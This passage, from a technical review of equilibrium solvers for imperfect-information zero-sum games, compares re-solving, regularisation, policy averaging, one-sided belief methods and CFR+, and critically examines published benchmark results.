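The program has no reason to do more than that. Suppose player 1 may also pass at stage 1 of matching pennies, for a certain payoff of 1/2. Always passing is clearly better than guessing, but the added option caps v at 0, so both are optimal. Moravčík and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, instead maximise the smallest improvement over all of player 2's histories, called the margin:

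maximise m
subject to m ≤ v(h2) − b(h2) for every h2,
v(h2) ≤ Q(h2, a2) for every h2 and every a2,
Σ d1(a1 | h1) = 1 for every h1, summed over a1, and d1(a1 | h1) ≥ 0

The original strategy gives m = 0, so the optimum is never negative. In the game with passing, the solution is to pass every time, which gives m = 1/2.

A margin of zero doesn't mean that the original strategy was good. In the variant where a match on tails pays 2, suppose player 1 originally guesses each side half the time. Then b is 1/2 if player 2 hid heads and 1 if it hid tails, and the margin must satisfy

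m ≤ g − 1/2 and m ≤ 2(1 − g) − 1

The solution is g = 1/2 with m = 0, so the program keeps a strategy with an exploitability of 1/6. It excludes the optimal g = 2/3 because that would lower player 1's payoff against tails from 1 to 2/3. But player 2 gave up 1/2 by mistakenly hiding tails instead of heads, so player 1 could safely give back some of that amount.

Brown and Sandholm's 2017 paper on safe and nested subgame solving calls such amounts gifts and uses them to relax the constraints. Subtracting the gift of 1/2 from b for tails changes the second constraint to m ≤ 2(1 − g) − 1/2. The solution becomes g = 2/3, with m = 1/6, which is optimal. But in the Coin Toss game, where player 2 may sell the coin instead of playing on, the same calculation lowers the probability of guessing heads from 1/2 only to 3/8, while the optimal probability is 1/4. This halves the exploitability from 25 cents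 to 12.5 cents.

Re-solving also requires a value b(h2) for every history player 2 could have, including those it would reach only by departing from its expected play. Delage and colleagues point out that their own solver can omit such histories, which makes its programs smaller. They also note that the options added for player 2 enlarge the game tree, and that solving an early subgame to the end is impractical in large games.

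Programs such as DeepStack, a poker player from 2017, therefore look only a few moves ahead and use neural networks to estimate the value of each history beyond that point. Different equilibria can give the same history different values. In matching pennies at q = 1/2, always guessing heads gives the two histories values of 1 and −1, while an even mixture of heads and tails gives both a value of 0. Only the even mixture is a safe strategy. Delage and colleagues cite researchers who say this ambiguity does not seem to cause trouble in practice.

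### Regularising the game

*Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota et al., 2023) removes the ties themselves. It starts from a public-belief game, in which each player announces its decision rule before using it. Both players then know the occupancy state and can solve the game by backward induction. However, an equilibrium of the game with announcements may not be an equilibrium of the original game.

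The variant with the double payoff for tails shows why. If player 2 announces q, player 1's best payoff is the larger of q and 2(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 2/3, where every guess is a best reply, so player 1 may always guess heads. Player 2 cannot exploit this in the game with announcements, because player 1 would reply differently to a different q. In the original game player 1 does not hear the announcement, so player 2 can exploit it by hiding tails.

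Regularisation adds a reward for randomising. With H for entropy, a measure of how evenly a rule spreads its probability, the payoff becomes

expected payoff + τ H(d1) − τ H(d2)

where τ is a small positive number. Player 1 then has exactly one best reply to each q, and player 2 has exactly one best announcement. They satisfy

ln(g / (1 − g)) = (3q − 2)/τ and ln(q / (1 − q)) = (2 − 3g)/τ

The second equation also gives player 2's best choice of q against a fixed g, because player 1's reply is optimal and changes smoothly with q, so a small change in the reply has no first-order effect on the payoff. Announcing q therefore makes no difference, and the backward-induction solution is also an equilibrium of the regularised game without announcements.

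That equilibrium is not exactly an equilibrium of the game without regularisation, but it approaches one as τ shrinks:

| τ | Probability of guessing heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.478 | 0.188 |
| 0.1 | 0.641 | 0.026 |
| 0.01 | 0.664 | 0.002 |

Escudie and colleagues object that the regularised solution may be highly exploitable in the original game. They accept that gradually reducing the regularisation can narrow the gap in experiments, but say there is no formal guarantee of recovering the exact value or an exact equilibrium. This is correct for a fixed τ, as the first row of the table shows. But Sokota and colleagues claim only that the regularised equilibria of the two games correspond and can come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium of the original game, not that they are exact for a fixed τ.

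A short calculation supports that second claim. In this example, each player's entropy term changes the payoff by at most τ ln 2, so a regularised equilibrium policy has an exploitability of at most 2τ ln 2. With T stages, A actions for each player and an entropy reward at every stage, the bound is 2Tτ ln A. The objection therefore holds against exact recovery at any positive τ, but there is a formal guarantee in the limit as τ approaches 0.

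It assumes an exact solution of the regularised game, and errors in that solution matter more as τ shrinks. Suppose a solver computes player 1's reply with a q that is 0.01 too high. At τ = 0.01, the probability of guessing heads rises from 0.664 to 0.975, and exploitability rises from 0.002 to about 0.62. At τ = 0.1, the same error raises exploitability only from 0.026 to about 0.08. A small τ brings the equilibrium close to the right one, but it also almost restores the tie between player 1's guesses, so a small error in q can change the reply a lot.

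### Averaging rules over iterations

Instead of trusting the rule from a single program, a solver can average the rules from many. The 2026 solver of Escudie and colleagues follows the two players' current policies forward from the start of the game. Then, working back from the last stage, it solves the program with one fixed later policy for each player at every occupancy state on that path. The new rule does not replace the old one. In iteration k, the solver computes

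new average = (1 − αₖ) · old average + αₖ · rule from the program

and then mixes in a small, shrinking amount of uniform play, so that no action disappears completely.

Their theorem states that the policies converge almost surely to the set of Nash equilibria. It assumes that the step sizes αₖ add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with αₖ = 1/(k + 2). It also assumes that random errors average out and that the programs closely follow a continuous process in which each player steadily improves its worst-case value. In the proof, they argue that the sum of the two players' exploitabilities keeps falling until it reaches zero.

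Matching pennies is a counterexample. At stage 0, player 2's program takes every later guess into account, so it always returns q = 1/2. At stage 1, player 1's program takes the current q as given and returns "always guess heads" whenever q is above 1/2. Start with q = 3/4 and g = 1/2, and use the step sizes above. Before any uniform play, the averages after k iterations are

q = 1/2 + 1/(4(k + 1)) and g = 1 − 1/(2(k + 1))

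Player 2's average approaches 1/2 from above and never crosses it, so player 1's program returns heads every time. After 99 iterations, q is 0.5025 and g is 0.995. Mixing in uniform play moves q closer to 1/2 but not past it. In the limit, player 1 always guesses heads, and this strategy has an exploitability of 1.

The continuous process has the same defect. Once q reaches 1/2, changing g brings no gain in player 1's program, whatever the value of g, and player 2 has no reason to change strategy either. According to the proof, if a small change would improve a player's worst-case value, the program at some stage will show a gain, because the change helps at occupancy states close to the current one and therefore, by continuity, at the current one too. That last step fails here, because lowering g helps when q is slightly below 1/2, hurts when q is slightly above, and makes no difference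 at 1/2.

Averaging works in fictitious play, an older method in which each player replies to the other's average. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages converge to equilibrium in zero-sum matrix games. If player 1 guesses heads too often, player 2 starts hiding tails. This pushes q below 1/2, and player 1 begins to guess tails. In the 2026 algorithm, player 2's program finds the safe choice immediately, so player 2 never punishes player 1's mistake.

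Escudie and colleagues report zero exploitability on short versions of a benchmark called matching pennies, but this appears to be a different game from the one in their 2025 paper. Its value over two stages is 0.4, twice the value in the 2025 paper, while the other two-stage benchmarks that appear in both papers have the same value in each. A value of 0.2 per stage would fit a game in which both players choose at the same time, and in such a game the program itself finds the right mixture.

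An appendix to the 2026 paper discusses a version of this problem, called "backward dependence", which it credits to Sokota and colleagues. According to the appendix, backward induction can fail in this way when players take turns, but games with simultaneous moves need no correction. Hidden-choice matching pennies is a counterexample to the second claim, because it is formally a simultaneous game in which one player's action at each stage has no effect.

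The correction itself is sound. It replaces the original game with a one-sided game in which player 2 sees player 1's past decision rules and may revise its whole policy, including its earlier moves:

W(d1 at stages 0 to t − 1) = max over d1 at stage t of min over π2 of W(d1 at stages 0 to t)

This is planning over occupancy sets, written as a game tree. In matching pennies, player 1's program at stage 1 then has the constraints v ≤ 2g − 1 and v ≤ 1 − 2g, so it returns g = 1/2 in every iteration and the average converges to the safe rule. Escudie and colleagues tested the corrected algorithm on Kuhn poker. It converged to the expected equilibrium, but they describe the implementation as a proof of concept.

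## Games where one player knows more: smaller programs

The greedy linear program grows with the number of private histories because each player must account for what the other may have seen. If the rules of the game remove some of that uncertainty, the program becomes much smaller.

### Both players see the state

Escudie and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that when both players see the state before every move, the occupancy state reduces to the state itself. Lloyd Shapley solved these games in 1953. At each state s, the stage problem is a matrix game:

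maximise v
subject to v ≤ Σ d1(a1) [r(s, a1, a2) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a1, a2) V(s′)] for every a2, summed over a1 and s′,
with d1 a probability distribution over player 1's actions

The linear program has one auxiliary variable and one inequality for each action of player 2. If the game has a last stage, the value function V can be computed by backward induction. Otherwise, V appears on both sides of its own equation, so a solver starts with a guess and solves the matrix games repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ.

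Suppose both players pick heads or tails, and player 1 gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. They play again after two heads and stop after anything else. With γ = 1/2, the value satisfies V = (1 + V/2)/(2 + V/2). Starting from 0, successive rounds of computation give 0.5, 0.556, 0.561 and 0.5615, and the limit is (√17 − 3)/2. This limit is irrational, so no single linear program with rational coefficients can produce it, although each round solves a linear program.

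*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) describes how a planner who is unsure of the transition probabilities can treat nature as an opponent who picks the worst ones.

If neither player sees the state but all actions and observations are public, the occupancy state reduces to a belief, a probability distribution over states that both players can compute. The stage problem is again a matrix game, but there are infinitely many beliefs.

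### Player 2 sees everything

In a one-sided game, player 1 sees only its own actions and observations, while player 2 sees those and the state. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2017) was motivated by security problems, where a defender wants a strategy that works even if the attacker has watched every patrol. If the real attacker knows less, the guarantee still holds but may be too cautious, as in the one-stage L/R game.

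Since h2 now contains both s and h1, player 2 has nothing to infer. Any two of its histories with the same s and h1 lead to the same future, so it can reply the same way after both. Both players know h1, so we can treat each h1 separately, and the occupancy state reduces to the belief b(s), the probability of s given h1.

The vector sets shrink too. For a fixed later policy of player 1, player 2's best reply depends only on the state, so the solver can take the minimum at each state in advance. A single vector α then replaces the whole set, and its entry α(s) is the payoff the policy guarantees from state s. The policy's worst-case value is the average of α(s) under b. The value of the game is the largest of these averages over all policies, so it is convex in b.

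Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, give the stage program for player 1 (the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2023). With z for player 1's observation, it reads

maximise Σ b(s) v(s), summed over s
subject to v(s) ≤ Σ d1(a1) r(s, a1, a2) + γ Σ p(s′, z | s, a1, a2) λ(a1, z, α) α(s′) for every s and a2,
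Σ λ(a1, z, α) = d1(a1) for every a1 and z, summed over the stored vectors α,
Σ d1(a1) = 1, d1 ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 0

In the first constraint, the first sum runs over a1 and the second over a1, z, s′ and α. The variable λ(a1, z, α) is the probability of taking a1 times the probability of following the policy corresponding to α if z then occurs. λ has the same role as θ in the general program, except that player 1 now chooses the later policy after seeing z.

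The program's size does not depend on how many stages have passed. With 10 states, two actions each, two observations and 10 stored vectors, it has 52 variables and 20 main inequalities. In the earlier example, the two-layer program had 51,200 main inequalities after three stages.

### Why player 2 must hide what it knows

The dual is player 2's stage program. The 2017 paper starts from this side and reads player 1's rule from the dual values. Let y(s, a2) be b(s) times the probability that player 2 takes a2 in state s:

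minimise w
subject to w ≥ Σ y(s, a2) r(s, a1, a2) + γ Σ u(a1, z) for every a1, with the first sum over s and a2 and the second over z,
u(a1, z) ≥ Σ y(s, a2) p(s′, z | s, a1, a2) α(s′) for every a1, z and stored α, summed over s, a2 and s′,
Σ y(s, a2) = b(s) for every s, summed over a2, and y ≥ 0

Player 1's program has one auxiliary variable for each state, because player 2 can choose a different reply in each. Player 2's program has a single bound w on the current stage, because player 1 must act without seeing the state. The variables u measure how much player 1 can gain later from the belief it forms from player 2's actions.

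A small game shows the effect of u. Gold is in either the left or the right chest, with probability 1/2 each, and only player 2 knows which. Each night, player 1 guards one chest and player 2 opens one. Player 1 loses 1 if player 2 opens the chest with the gold while player 1 guards the other. Player 1 sees which chest player 2 opened but does not learn its losses until the game ends.

If the game lasts one night, player 2 should open the gold chest, and player 1 loses 1/2 on average. Suppose instead that it lasts two nights, without discounting, and that player 2 opens the gold chest on the first night with probability x, where x is at least 1/2. Player 1 loses x/2 that night. It then believes that the opened chest holds the gold with probability x, so it guards that chest and loses 1 − x on the second night. The total is 1 − x/2, which is highest at x = 1/2. Player 2 should therefore open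 a chest at random on the first night and use its knowledge only on the second. Player 1 then loses 3/4 in total, compared with 1/2 if player 2 always opens the gold chest on the first night.

### The belief is not enough for player 1

Player 2 can play a one-sided game by tracking the belief b and solving its stage program at each stage. The belief depends on player 2's past decision rules, which it knows, and on player 1's actions, which it sees, but not on the probabilities with which player 1 chose those actions.

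Player 1 cannot safely do the same, because it doesn't know player 2's past rules. If player 2 opened a chest at random on the first night, the belief on the second night is still 1/2 for each chest, and every way of guarding is optimal at that belief. But suppose player 1 guarded each chest with probability 1/2 on the first night and always guards the left one on the second. Player 2 can then open the gold chest on both nights, and player 1 loses an average of 1 instead of 3/4. The same safety problem arises in hidden-choice matching pennies, and Horák and colleagues illustrate it with a version of that game.

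Player 1's own program avoids the problem. Let g be the probability of guarding left on the first night, and let m and n be the probabilities of guarding left on the second night after player 2 has opened the left and the right chest respectively. With the vectors for "guard left" and "guard right" stored, the constraints become

v(L) ≤ −(1 − g) − (1 − m) and v(L) ≤ −(1 − n),
v(R) ≤ −g − n and v(R) ≤ −m

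In each line, the first bound applies if player 2 opens the gold chest on the first night, and the second applies if player 2 opens the other chest. A solution is g = 1/2, m = 3/4 and n = 1/4, with v(L) = v(R) = −3/4. So on the second night, there should be a 3/4 probability that player 1 guards the chest player 2 opened on the first night.

To play this way, player 1 remembers a value vector instead of a belief. After player 2 opens the left chest, the vector is (−1/4, −3/4). Its entries are the values player 1 must still secure if the gold is on the left and if it is on the right. Guarding left with probability 3/4 secures both. In general, player 1 starts with the vector that is best at the initial belief, uses the decision rule stored with it, and moves to the mixture of later vectors that the program assigned to player 1's action and observation.

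### Repeated games with a fixed state

In the chest game the state never changes and all actions are public. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied such repeated games with incomplete information in the 1960s, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Their recursion for the total payoff over n stages is

Vₙ(b) = max over d1 of min over d2 of [ρ(b, d1, d2) + Σ Pr(a2) Vₙ₋₁(b after a2)], summed over a2

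where ρ is the expected payoff of the current stage. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a2 is b(s) d2(a2 | s) / Pr(a2). The possible new beliefs always average to b, and Vₙ₋₁ is convex, so an action that reveals something can only raise the second term or leave it unchanged. Player 2 has to weigh that cost against what it gains at the current stage.

For the chest game, the recursion gives average losses per night of 1/2 over one night, 3/8 over two and 1/3 over three. Aumann and Maschler found that as a game gets longer, the average payoff approaches the highest convex function that nowhere exceeds U, where U(b) is the value of a single stage in which player 2 ignores what it knows. In the chest game, U is −q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the gold is on the left. This function is convex, so in the long run player 2 does best to reveal almost nothing, and player 1 loses 1/4 per night.

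Player 2 sometimes does best by revealing part of what it knows. Suppose the players repeat the L/R game many times with the same hidden letter, and player 1 sees player 2's replies but not its own payoffs. At q = 1/2, player 1 averages 1 per stage if player 2 ignores the letter and 7/8 if player 2 fully reveals it. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 3/4 by revealing it partially. Under L, player 2 always replies r. Under R, it tosses a coin before the first stage to decide whether to always reply r or to mix l and r equally throughout. If player 2 always replies r, player 1 comes to assign probability 2/3 to L, and T and B each give it an expected payoff of 2/3. Otherwise player 1 learns that the letter is R and can get 1. The average is ¾ · ⅔ + ¼ · 1 = 3/4. At the first stage, player 2 replies r under R with probability 3/4, as in the dual solution for the one-stage game.

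Lichun Li and Jeff Shamma showed how to compute optimal strategies for finite games of this kind with smaller linear programs. Player 1's actions reveal nothing about the state and do not change it, so both players can ignore them when choosing later actions. Writing k for the list of player 2's past actions, player 1's program is

maximise Σ b(s) v(s, ∅), summed over s
subject to v(s, k) ≤ Σ d1(a1 | k) r(s, a1, a2) + v(s, ka2) for every s, k and a2, summed over a1,
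with d1 a decision rule at every k, and v equal to 0 after the last stage

Although player 1 moves many times, the program can use player 1's action probabilities directly without multiplying them together, because player 1's earlier actions do not affect how likely later situations are. The dual gives player 2's strategy as a realization plan for each state. With three stages, ten actions for player 1 and two for player 2, player 1 must choose at 7 lists of player 2's actions, compared with 421 lists of both players' actions.

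The number of lists still grows exponentially with the number of stages. To avoid storing a rule for each list, player 1 can keep one target for each state, a(s), which is the total payoff it must still secure if the state is s. After player 2 takes a2, the new target is

a′(s) = a(s) − Σ d1(a1) r(s, a1, a2), summed over a1

In the chest game, the targets start at −3/4 for both chests. If player 2 opens the left chest on the first night, player 1 has accounted for an expected loss of 1/2 if the gold is there and 0 if it is not. The new targets are therefore −1/4 for the left chest and −3/4 for the right, the same vector as before. At every later stage, player 1 needs a rule that can still meet the target in every state, but never has to guess how player 2 chose its actions.

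The starting targets come from a dual program, as the dual values of player 2's constraints Σ y(s, a2) = b(s). They measure how the value changes with the weight of each state. If the gold is on the left with probability 0.4, the two-night targets are −1 for left and −1/2 for right, so player 1 accepts a larger loss in the less likely case. Li, Langbort and Shamma (2017) call such numbers regrets. In their games both players have private types, so each player keeps a regret for every type of the opponent, along with a belief about its own type based on what its actions have revealed.

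### Searching with upper and lower bounds

When the state can change and the game has no last stage, a solver can only approximate V. The 2017 algorithm of Horák and colleagues keeps a lower and an upper bound on V. The lower bound is the maximum of the stored value vectors. The upper bound is built from a list of beliefs with a value stored for each. Because V is convex, it never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so interpolating between the stored values gives an upper bound at other beliefs. This simple interpolation is not valid in two-sided games, where the value need not be convex in the occupancy state.

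The lower bound starts from a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, and the upper bound from a version of the game in which player 1 also sees the state. Each trial follows a path of beliefs from the start of the game. Player 2's rule along the path comes from the lower bound and player 1's from the upper bound, so each rule is optimistic for the player who uses it. The solver moves to the next belief where the gap between the bounds, weighted by the probability of reaching that belief, exceeds the tolerance by the most. When no next belief exceeds its tolerance, the solver works back along the path and adds a vector and a point at each belief.

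In the two-night chest game, the lower bound starts at −1. On the first trial, player 2's optimistic rule is to open the chest with the gold at once. This leads to a belief of 0 or 1, where the solver learns to guard that chest. Once it has learned this for both chests, player 2's rule changes to opening a chest at random, and the search moves to the belief 1/2. The update there brings both bounds at the start to −3/4.

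The tolerance grows roughly like ε/γᵗ with the stage t, where ε is the desired final gap, because discounting makes later errors count for less. Player 2 could otherwise steer play to slightly different beliefs forever, so the solver lowers the tolerance a little. Settling one belief then also settles every belief within a distance R of it. Only finitely many beliefs can lie at least R apart, so the search ends. R must be below (1 − γ)ε/(2(U − L)), where U and L are the highest and lowest possible discounted payoffs. With γ = 0.95, a payoff range of 100 and a final gap of 1, that limit is 0.00025, so the guarantee allows for an enormous number of beliefs.

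In practice the solver needed far fewer. Horák and colleagues used γ = 0.95 and scaled the games so that their values lay in a range of 100, then ran the solver until the gap was at most 1:

| Game | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two pursuers chasing an evader on a 3 × 3 grid | 143 states | 9 seconds |
| The same on a 3 × 6 grid | 1,299 states | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder crossing two checkpoint zones, three defenders | 4,656 states | 27 minutes |
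| Intruder crossing two checkpoint zones, two defenders | 964 states | 3.5 hours |
| Patrolling a graph, attacks take 3 moves | 7 to 15 vertices | every game within 12 minutes |
| Patrolling a graph, attacks take 4 moves | 13 vertices | 60% of games within 10 hours |

The number of states is a poor predictor of difficulty. The smaller intruder game took almost eight times as long to solve as the larger one. Horák and colleagues attribute this to the harder coordination problem when the first zone has only one defender.

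### Restricted actions and false observations

*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, September 2026) applies the one-sided method to an agent whose observations an adversary can falsify. At each step the adversary sees the true state s and reports a state from B(s), a set of states close to s. The agent sees only this report before it acts. Earlier work mostly assumed that both sides ignore the past, but here both may use their whole history.

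Kaplowitz and colleagues fit this into a one-sided game with simultaneous moves by using the usual translation for games with turns, which splits each step into a stage for the report followed by a stage for the agent's action. This doubles the number of stages, so they change the discount factor from γ to √γ and divide the rewards by √γ to keep the totals the same.

In the new game, the actions available to player 2 may depend on the true state, but those available to player 1 may depend only on what player 1 knows. Otherwise, player 1's list of legal actions could reveal the state, and a single rule d1 might be illegal in some of the states it has to cover. Under this assumption, the stage program changes little. Its constraints cover only the allowed actions, and the solver keeps a separate collection of value vectors for each set of states that player 1 considers possible. Kaplowitz and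 colleagues prove that the search still ends with bounds at most ε apart and that the two resulting strategies form an ε-equilibrium. The theorem requires finite sets of states, actions and observations, a discount factor below 1 and a known initial distribution.

They also prove that some of these games have no policy that is best from every starting state, which is why the initial distribution is necessary. In their example, the agent does best in one state by always taking the first action, while in another it must sometimes take the second. The adversary can send the same reports in both cases, so the agent cannot tell them apart, however much memory it has. The shape of V leads to the same conclusion, since a single policy has a linear worst-case value and cannot be optimal at every belief unless V is linear too.

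Memory can help either side. In a two-step test game, the agent's first action determines whether the second state is one of s2 and s3 or one of s1 and s2. The adversary wants s2 to look like s3 in the first case and s1 to look like s2 in the second. Without memory, it must use the same reporting rule for s2 in both cases, which lets the agent secure a value of 0.25. If both sides have memory, the value falls to 0. In the video game Freeway, memory helped the agent. The value was 0.759 when neither side had memory and 0.817 when both did, compared with 0.857 without an adversary. Kaplowitz and colleagues had to make the starting position uncertain for this test, because from the usual start a fixed list of moves was optimal and false observations made no difference.

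On randomly generated games with four actions, the solver took 52 seconds on average for 8 steps and about 200,000 states. A game with 10 steps and 3.1 million states took 2,200 seconds and 8.6 GB of memory. To approximate games without discounting, Kaplowitz and colleagues set γ to 0.999, where the theoretical guarantee becomes very weak. With ε = 0.01 and rewards spanning a range of 1, the proof requires a distance between beliefs below about 2.5 billionths, although the solver converged much sooner than this suggests. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* removes the discount factor instead. In its games, player 1 incurs a cost for every move until play reaches a target state, and the solver works through a series of depth-limited versions.

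## What solvers built on the program have achieved

In a one-sided game, a solver can work with beliefs over the hidden state. When both players have private histories, it works with occupancy states. There are infinitely many of these, so the solver has to select the ones at which to solve a linear program. Three algorithms select them differently, and their published tests use largely the same set of small games.

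### Where each solver runs its program

The heuristic search value iteration of Delage and colleagues follows one path of occupancy states at a time. At each stage, it solves one program per player to find a rule that is optimistic for that player, then moves to the occupancy state the two rules produce. At the last stage, it solves the one-stage game exactly. It then works back through the stages, solving the dual programs and storing the resulting mixtures of strategies with their bounds. A path ends early if the upper and lower bounds are already close, and the run ends when the bounds at the start of the game differ by at most ε. In the experiments, ε was 1% of the widest possible range of total rewards. The Lipschitz constant was twice what their theorem requires, which loosens the bounds and may have slowed the search.

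Point-based value iteration, the 2025 algorithm of Escudie and colleagues, first collects a sample of occupancy states. It starts from the initial one, tries decision rules and opponent actions one stage ahead, and keeps the conditional occupancy states that lie farthest from those it already has. Each round of sampling at most doubles their number. Then, from the last stage to the first, the algorithm solves the greedy linear program at the sampled occupancy states and stores a new vector set for each solution. It repeats the cycle with a larger sample until the values settle. The pseudocode has no numerical test for when they have settled, but the experiments had a two-hour limit.

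Escudie and colleagues introduced conservative policy iteration, the averaging method described earlier, in October 2026. Each iteration solves one program per player at every stage, or 200 programs for a two-player game with 100 stages. After each iteration, the solver keeps only the two averaged policies and their vector sets, with no growing sample. It stops when exploitability falls below a target, but the paper states neither the target nor the time limit.

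### A rival without linear programs

All three papers compare their solver with CFR+, a version of counterfactual regret minimisation that Oskari Tammelin published in 2014. CFR+ passes through the game tree repeatedly. For every action at each private history, it keeps a running total of how much more the player would have earned by always choosing that action there. This total is called the regret. CFR+ weights the amounts it adds by the probability that chance and the opponent allow play to reach the history. The next policy chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets.

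If three actions have total regrets of 3, 1 and −2, the player takes them with probabilities 3/4, 1/4 and 0. The older method, CFR, leaves the last total at −2, but CFR+ resets it to 0, so the action comes back into use as soon as it does well. In a zero-sum game with perfect recall, the average of the policies approaches an equilibrium. Each pass takes little computation compared with solving a linear program, but the standard version has to visit the whole tree and store numbers for every history.

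### The 2025 experiments

Escudie and colleagues used eight games. In the two tiger games, players listen for a tiger behind one of two doors and decide when to open one. In recycling, two robots with limited batteries compete to collect rubbish. In the broadcast-channel game, two nodes share a channel that only one can use at a time. In pursuit–evasion, players move on a grid and see each other only from adjacent cells. Several were originally cooperative, and researchers made them competitive by changing the rewards.

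| Game | Hidden states | Actions (player 1, player 2) | Observations for each player | Player 1's possible histories at the fourth stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 3 | 2, 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Broadcast channel | 4 | 2, 2 | 2 | 64 |
| Recycling | 4 | 3, 3 | 2 | 216 |
| Adversarial tiger | 2 | 3, 2 | 2 | 216 |
| Competitive tiger | 2 | 4, 4 | 3 | 1,728 |
| Pursuit–evasion (three versions) | 16 to 81 | 4, 4 | 6 | 13,824 |

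The last column counts every combination of actions and observations, some of which may never occur. The pursuit–evasion games ran for up to four stages and the others for up to ten. The next table shows how many games each method finished within its limits of time and memory:

| Stages | Games tested | Point-based iteration | Heuristic search | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
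| 4 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Heuristic search finished only matching pennies when games had four to six stages, and it finished no games with seven or more. Whenever CFR+ failed, it ran out of memory. The two variants of point-based iteration with pruning never failed, and the variant without pruning failed only once, when it timed out on competitive tiger with ten stages.

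Finishing did not always mean finding a good policy. On the five games other than pursuit–evasion, no variant's exploitability exceeded 0.09 in games of up to seven stages. The results for pursuit–evasion with four stages were much worse:

| Version | No pruning: value, exploitability | Pruned variant 2 | Pruned variant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x2 | −22, 37 | −26, 48 | −28, 1 |
| 3x3x2 | 0, 95 | −6, 9 | 0, 6 |
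| 3x3x1 | 0, 6 | −6, 6 | 0, 0 |

Rewards in these games are never positive, so a value of 0 means that player 1, the evader, never gets caught. In the 3x3x2 version, the unpruned variant estimated a value of exactly 0, but a best-responding pursuer could hold the variant's policy to −95 or worse. There are two possible causes, both discussed earlier. The stored vector sets may have left out the pursuer's best replies, or the estimate may have been sound while the policy, built from rules along a single path, was unsafe. The published numbers are not enough to tell which.

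For games with ten stages, computing a best response to the policies from point-based iteration exceeded its budget, so the table gives no exploitability for them. The values alone are weak evidence. On the broadcast channel, the three variants returned 0.17, 0.18 and 0.20. The 2026 solver found 0.18 for the same game, with an exploitability of 0.01, which suggests that 0.20 is too high.

Escudie and colleagues overstate their results for the short games when they write that at least one variant significantly outperforms both rivals on every benchmark. Heuristic search also reached an exploitability of zero on all eight two-stage games. For longer games, the table shows a large advantage over heuristic search.

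### The 2026 experiments

The 2026 paper drops competitive tiger and all the pursuit–evasion games, which have the most histories, and runs some of the remaining four for much longer. At 100 stages, Escudie and colleagues report:

| Game | Method | Time | Value | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel | Conservative policy iteration | 1,920 | 1.06 | 0.03 |
| Broadcast channel | CFR+ | 10,042 | 1.06 | 0.2 |
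| Recycling | Conservative policy iteration | 4,180 | 4.9 | 0.68 |
| Recycling | CFR+ | 13,087 | 4.96 | 2 |

Point-based iteration and heuristic search both timed out on these games.

The paper gives no unit for its running times, but seconds fit best. Its times for heuristic search on matching pennies with four and five stages are 4 and 60, close to the 5 seconds and one minute that Delage and colleagues had reported. If the unit is seconds, the broadcast-channel game took 32 minutes with conservative policy iteration and 2 hours 47 minutes with CFR+.

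The times for CFR+ include the time spent measuring exploitability, which conservative policy iteration gets from its own programs with almost no extra computation. A second table excludes this measurement time, which can be most of the total. On adversarial tiger with ten stages, CFR+ took 3,901 seconds with the measurements and 556 without them, while conservative policy iteration took 824. The second table stops before 100 stages, so the difference in speed without measurement time is unknown there. The difference in exploitability does not depend on whether measurement time is counted, though the paper describes its exploitability figures as approximate and those for CFR+ as increasingly noisy in longer games.

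An exploitability of 0.68 is about a seventh of the value of the recycling game, so at this length the new solver found a better policy than CFR+ but not one close to optimal.

In medium-length games, the older point-based method sometimes found better policies. With ten stages, its exploitability was 0.18 on adversarial tiger and 0.06 on recycling, compared with 0.24 and 0.07 for conservative policy iteration. But on recycling it took 3,232 seconds, compared with 505 for conservative policy iteration. Escudie and colleagues suggest that methods that cover many occupancy states do better on adversarial tiger, while conservative policy iteration covers only those its current policies reach.

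Results for the same algorithm also differ between the 2025 and 2026 papers. On adversarial tiger with seven stages, two of the three point-based variants had an exploitability of 0.00 in the 2025 paper, while the 2026 table gives 0.1. The runs may have stopped at different times.

### Why CFR+ no longer ran out of memory

In the 2025 experiments, CFR+ used the ordinary game tree. It ran out of memory at the fourth stage of competitive tiger, where each player can have up to 1,728 histories, which makes almost three million pairs of histories. It succeeded on ten-stage matching pennies because each player has at most 512 histories there.

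For the 2026 paper, Escudie and colleagues rewrote CFR+ to use occupancy states and to treat equivalent histories as one. Two of a player's histories are equivalent if they imply the same probabilities for the hidden state and for the opponent's history, so the player has no reason to act differently after them. Delage and colleagues had already compressed histories this way in their heuristic search.

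Grouping equivalent histories can greatly reduce the number a solver must handle. In 50-stage repeated hidden-choice matching pennies, player 2 has more than 500 trillion possible histories by the end, but they form two groups because only player 2's last pick affects the next payoff. Player 1 has seen nothing informative, so all its histories form one group. In the broadcast-channel game, each player has about 4 × 10⁵⁹ possible histories at the hundredth stage. No solver could list them all, so the 100-stage result depends on most of them being equivalent or never occurring.

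The grouping depends on how player 2 has played. If player 2 changes its earlier decision rules, two histories of player 1 that were equivalent may imply different things about player 2. Grouping therefore preserves the value at a given occupancy state but does not by itself make the resulting policy safe.

A further table in the 2026 paper has runs "with no pruning mechanism applied", with a reference to the work that introduced the grouping. With five stages, the times in seconds change as follows:

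| Game | Conservative policy iteration: with reduction | Without | CFR+: with reduction | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel | 29 | 2,176 | 82 | 1,614 |
| Recycling | 213 | 5,146 | 239 | 7,611 |
| Adversarial tiger | 82 | 2,082 | 91 | 2,583 |

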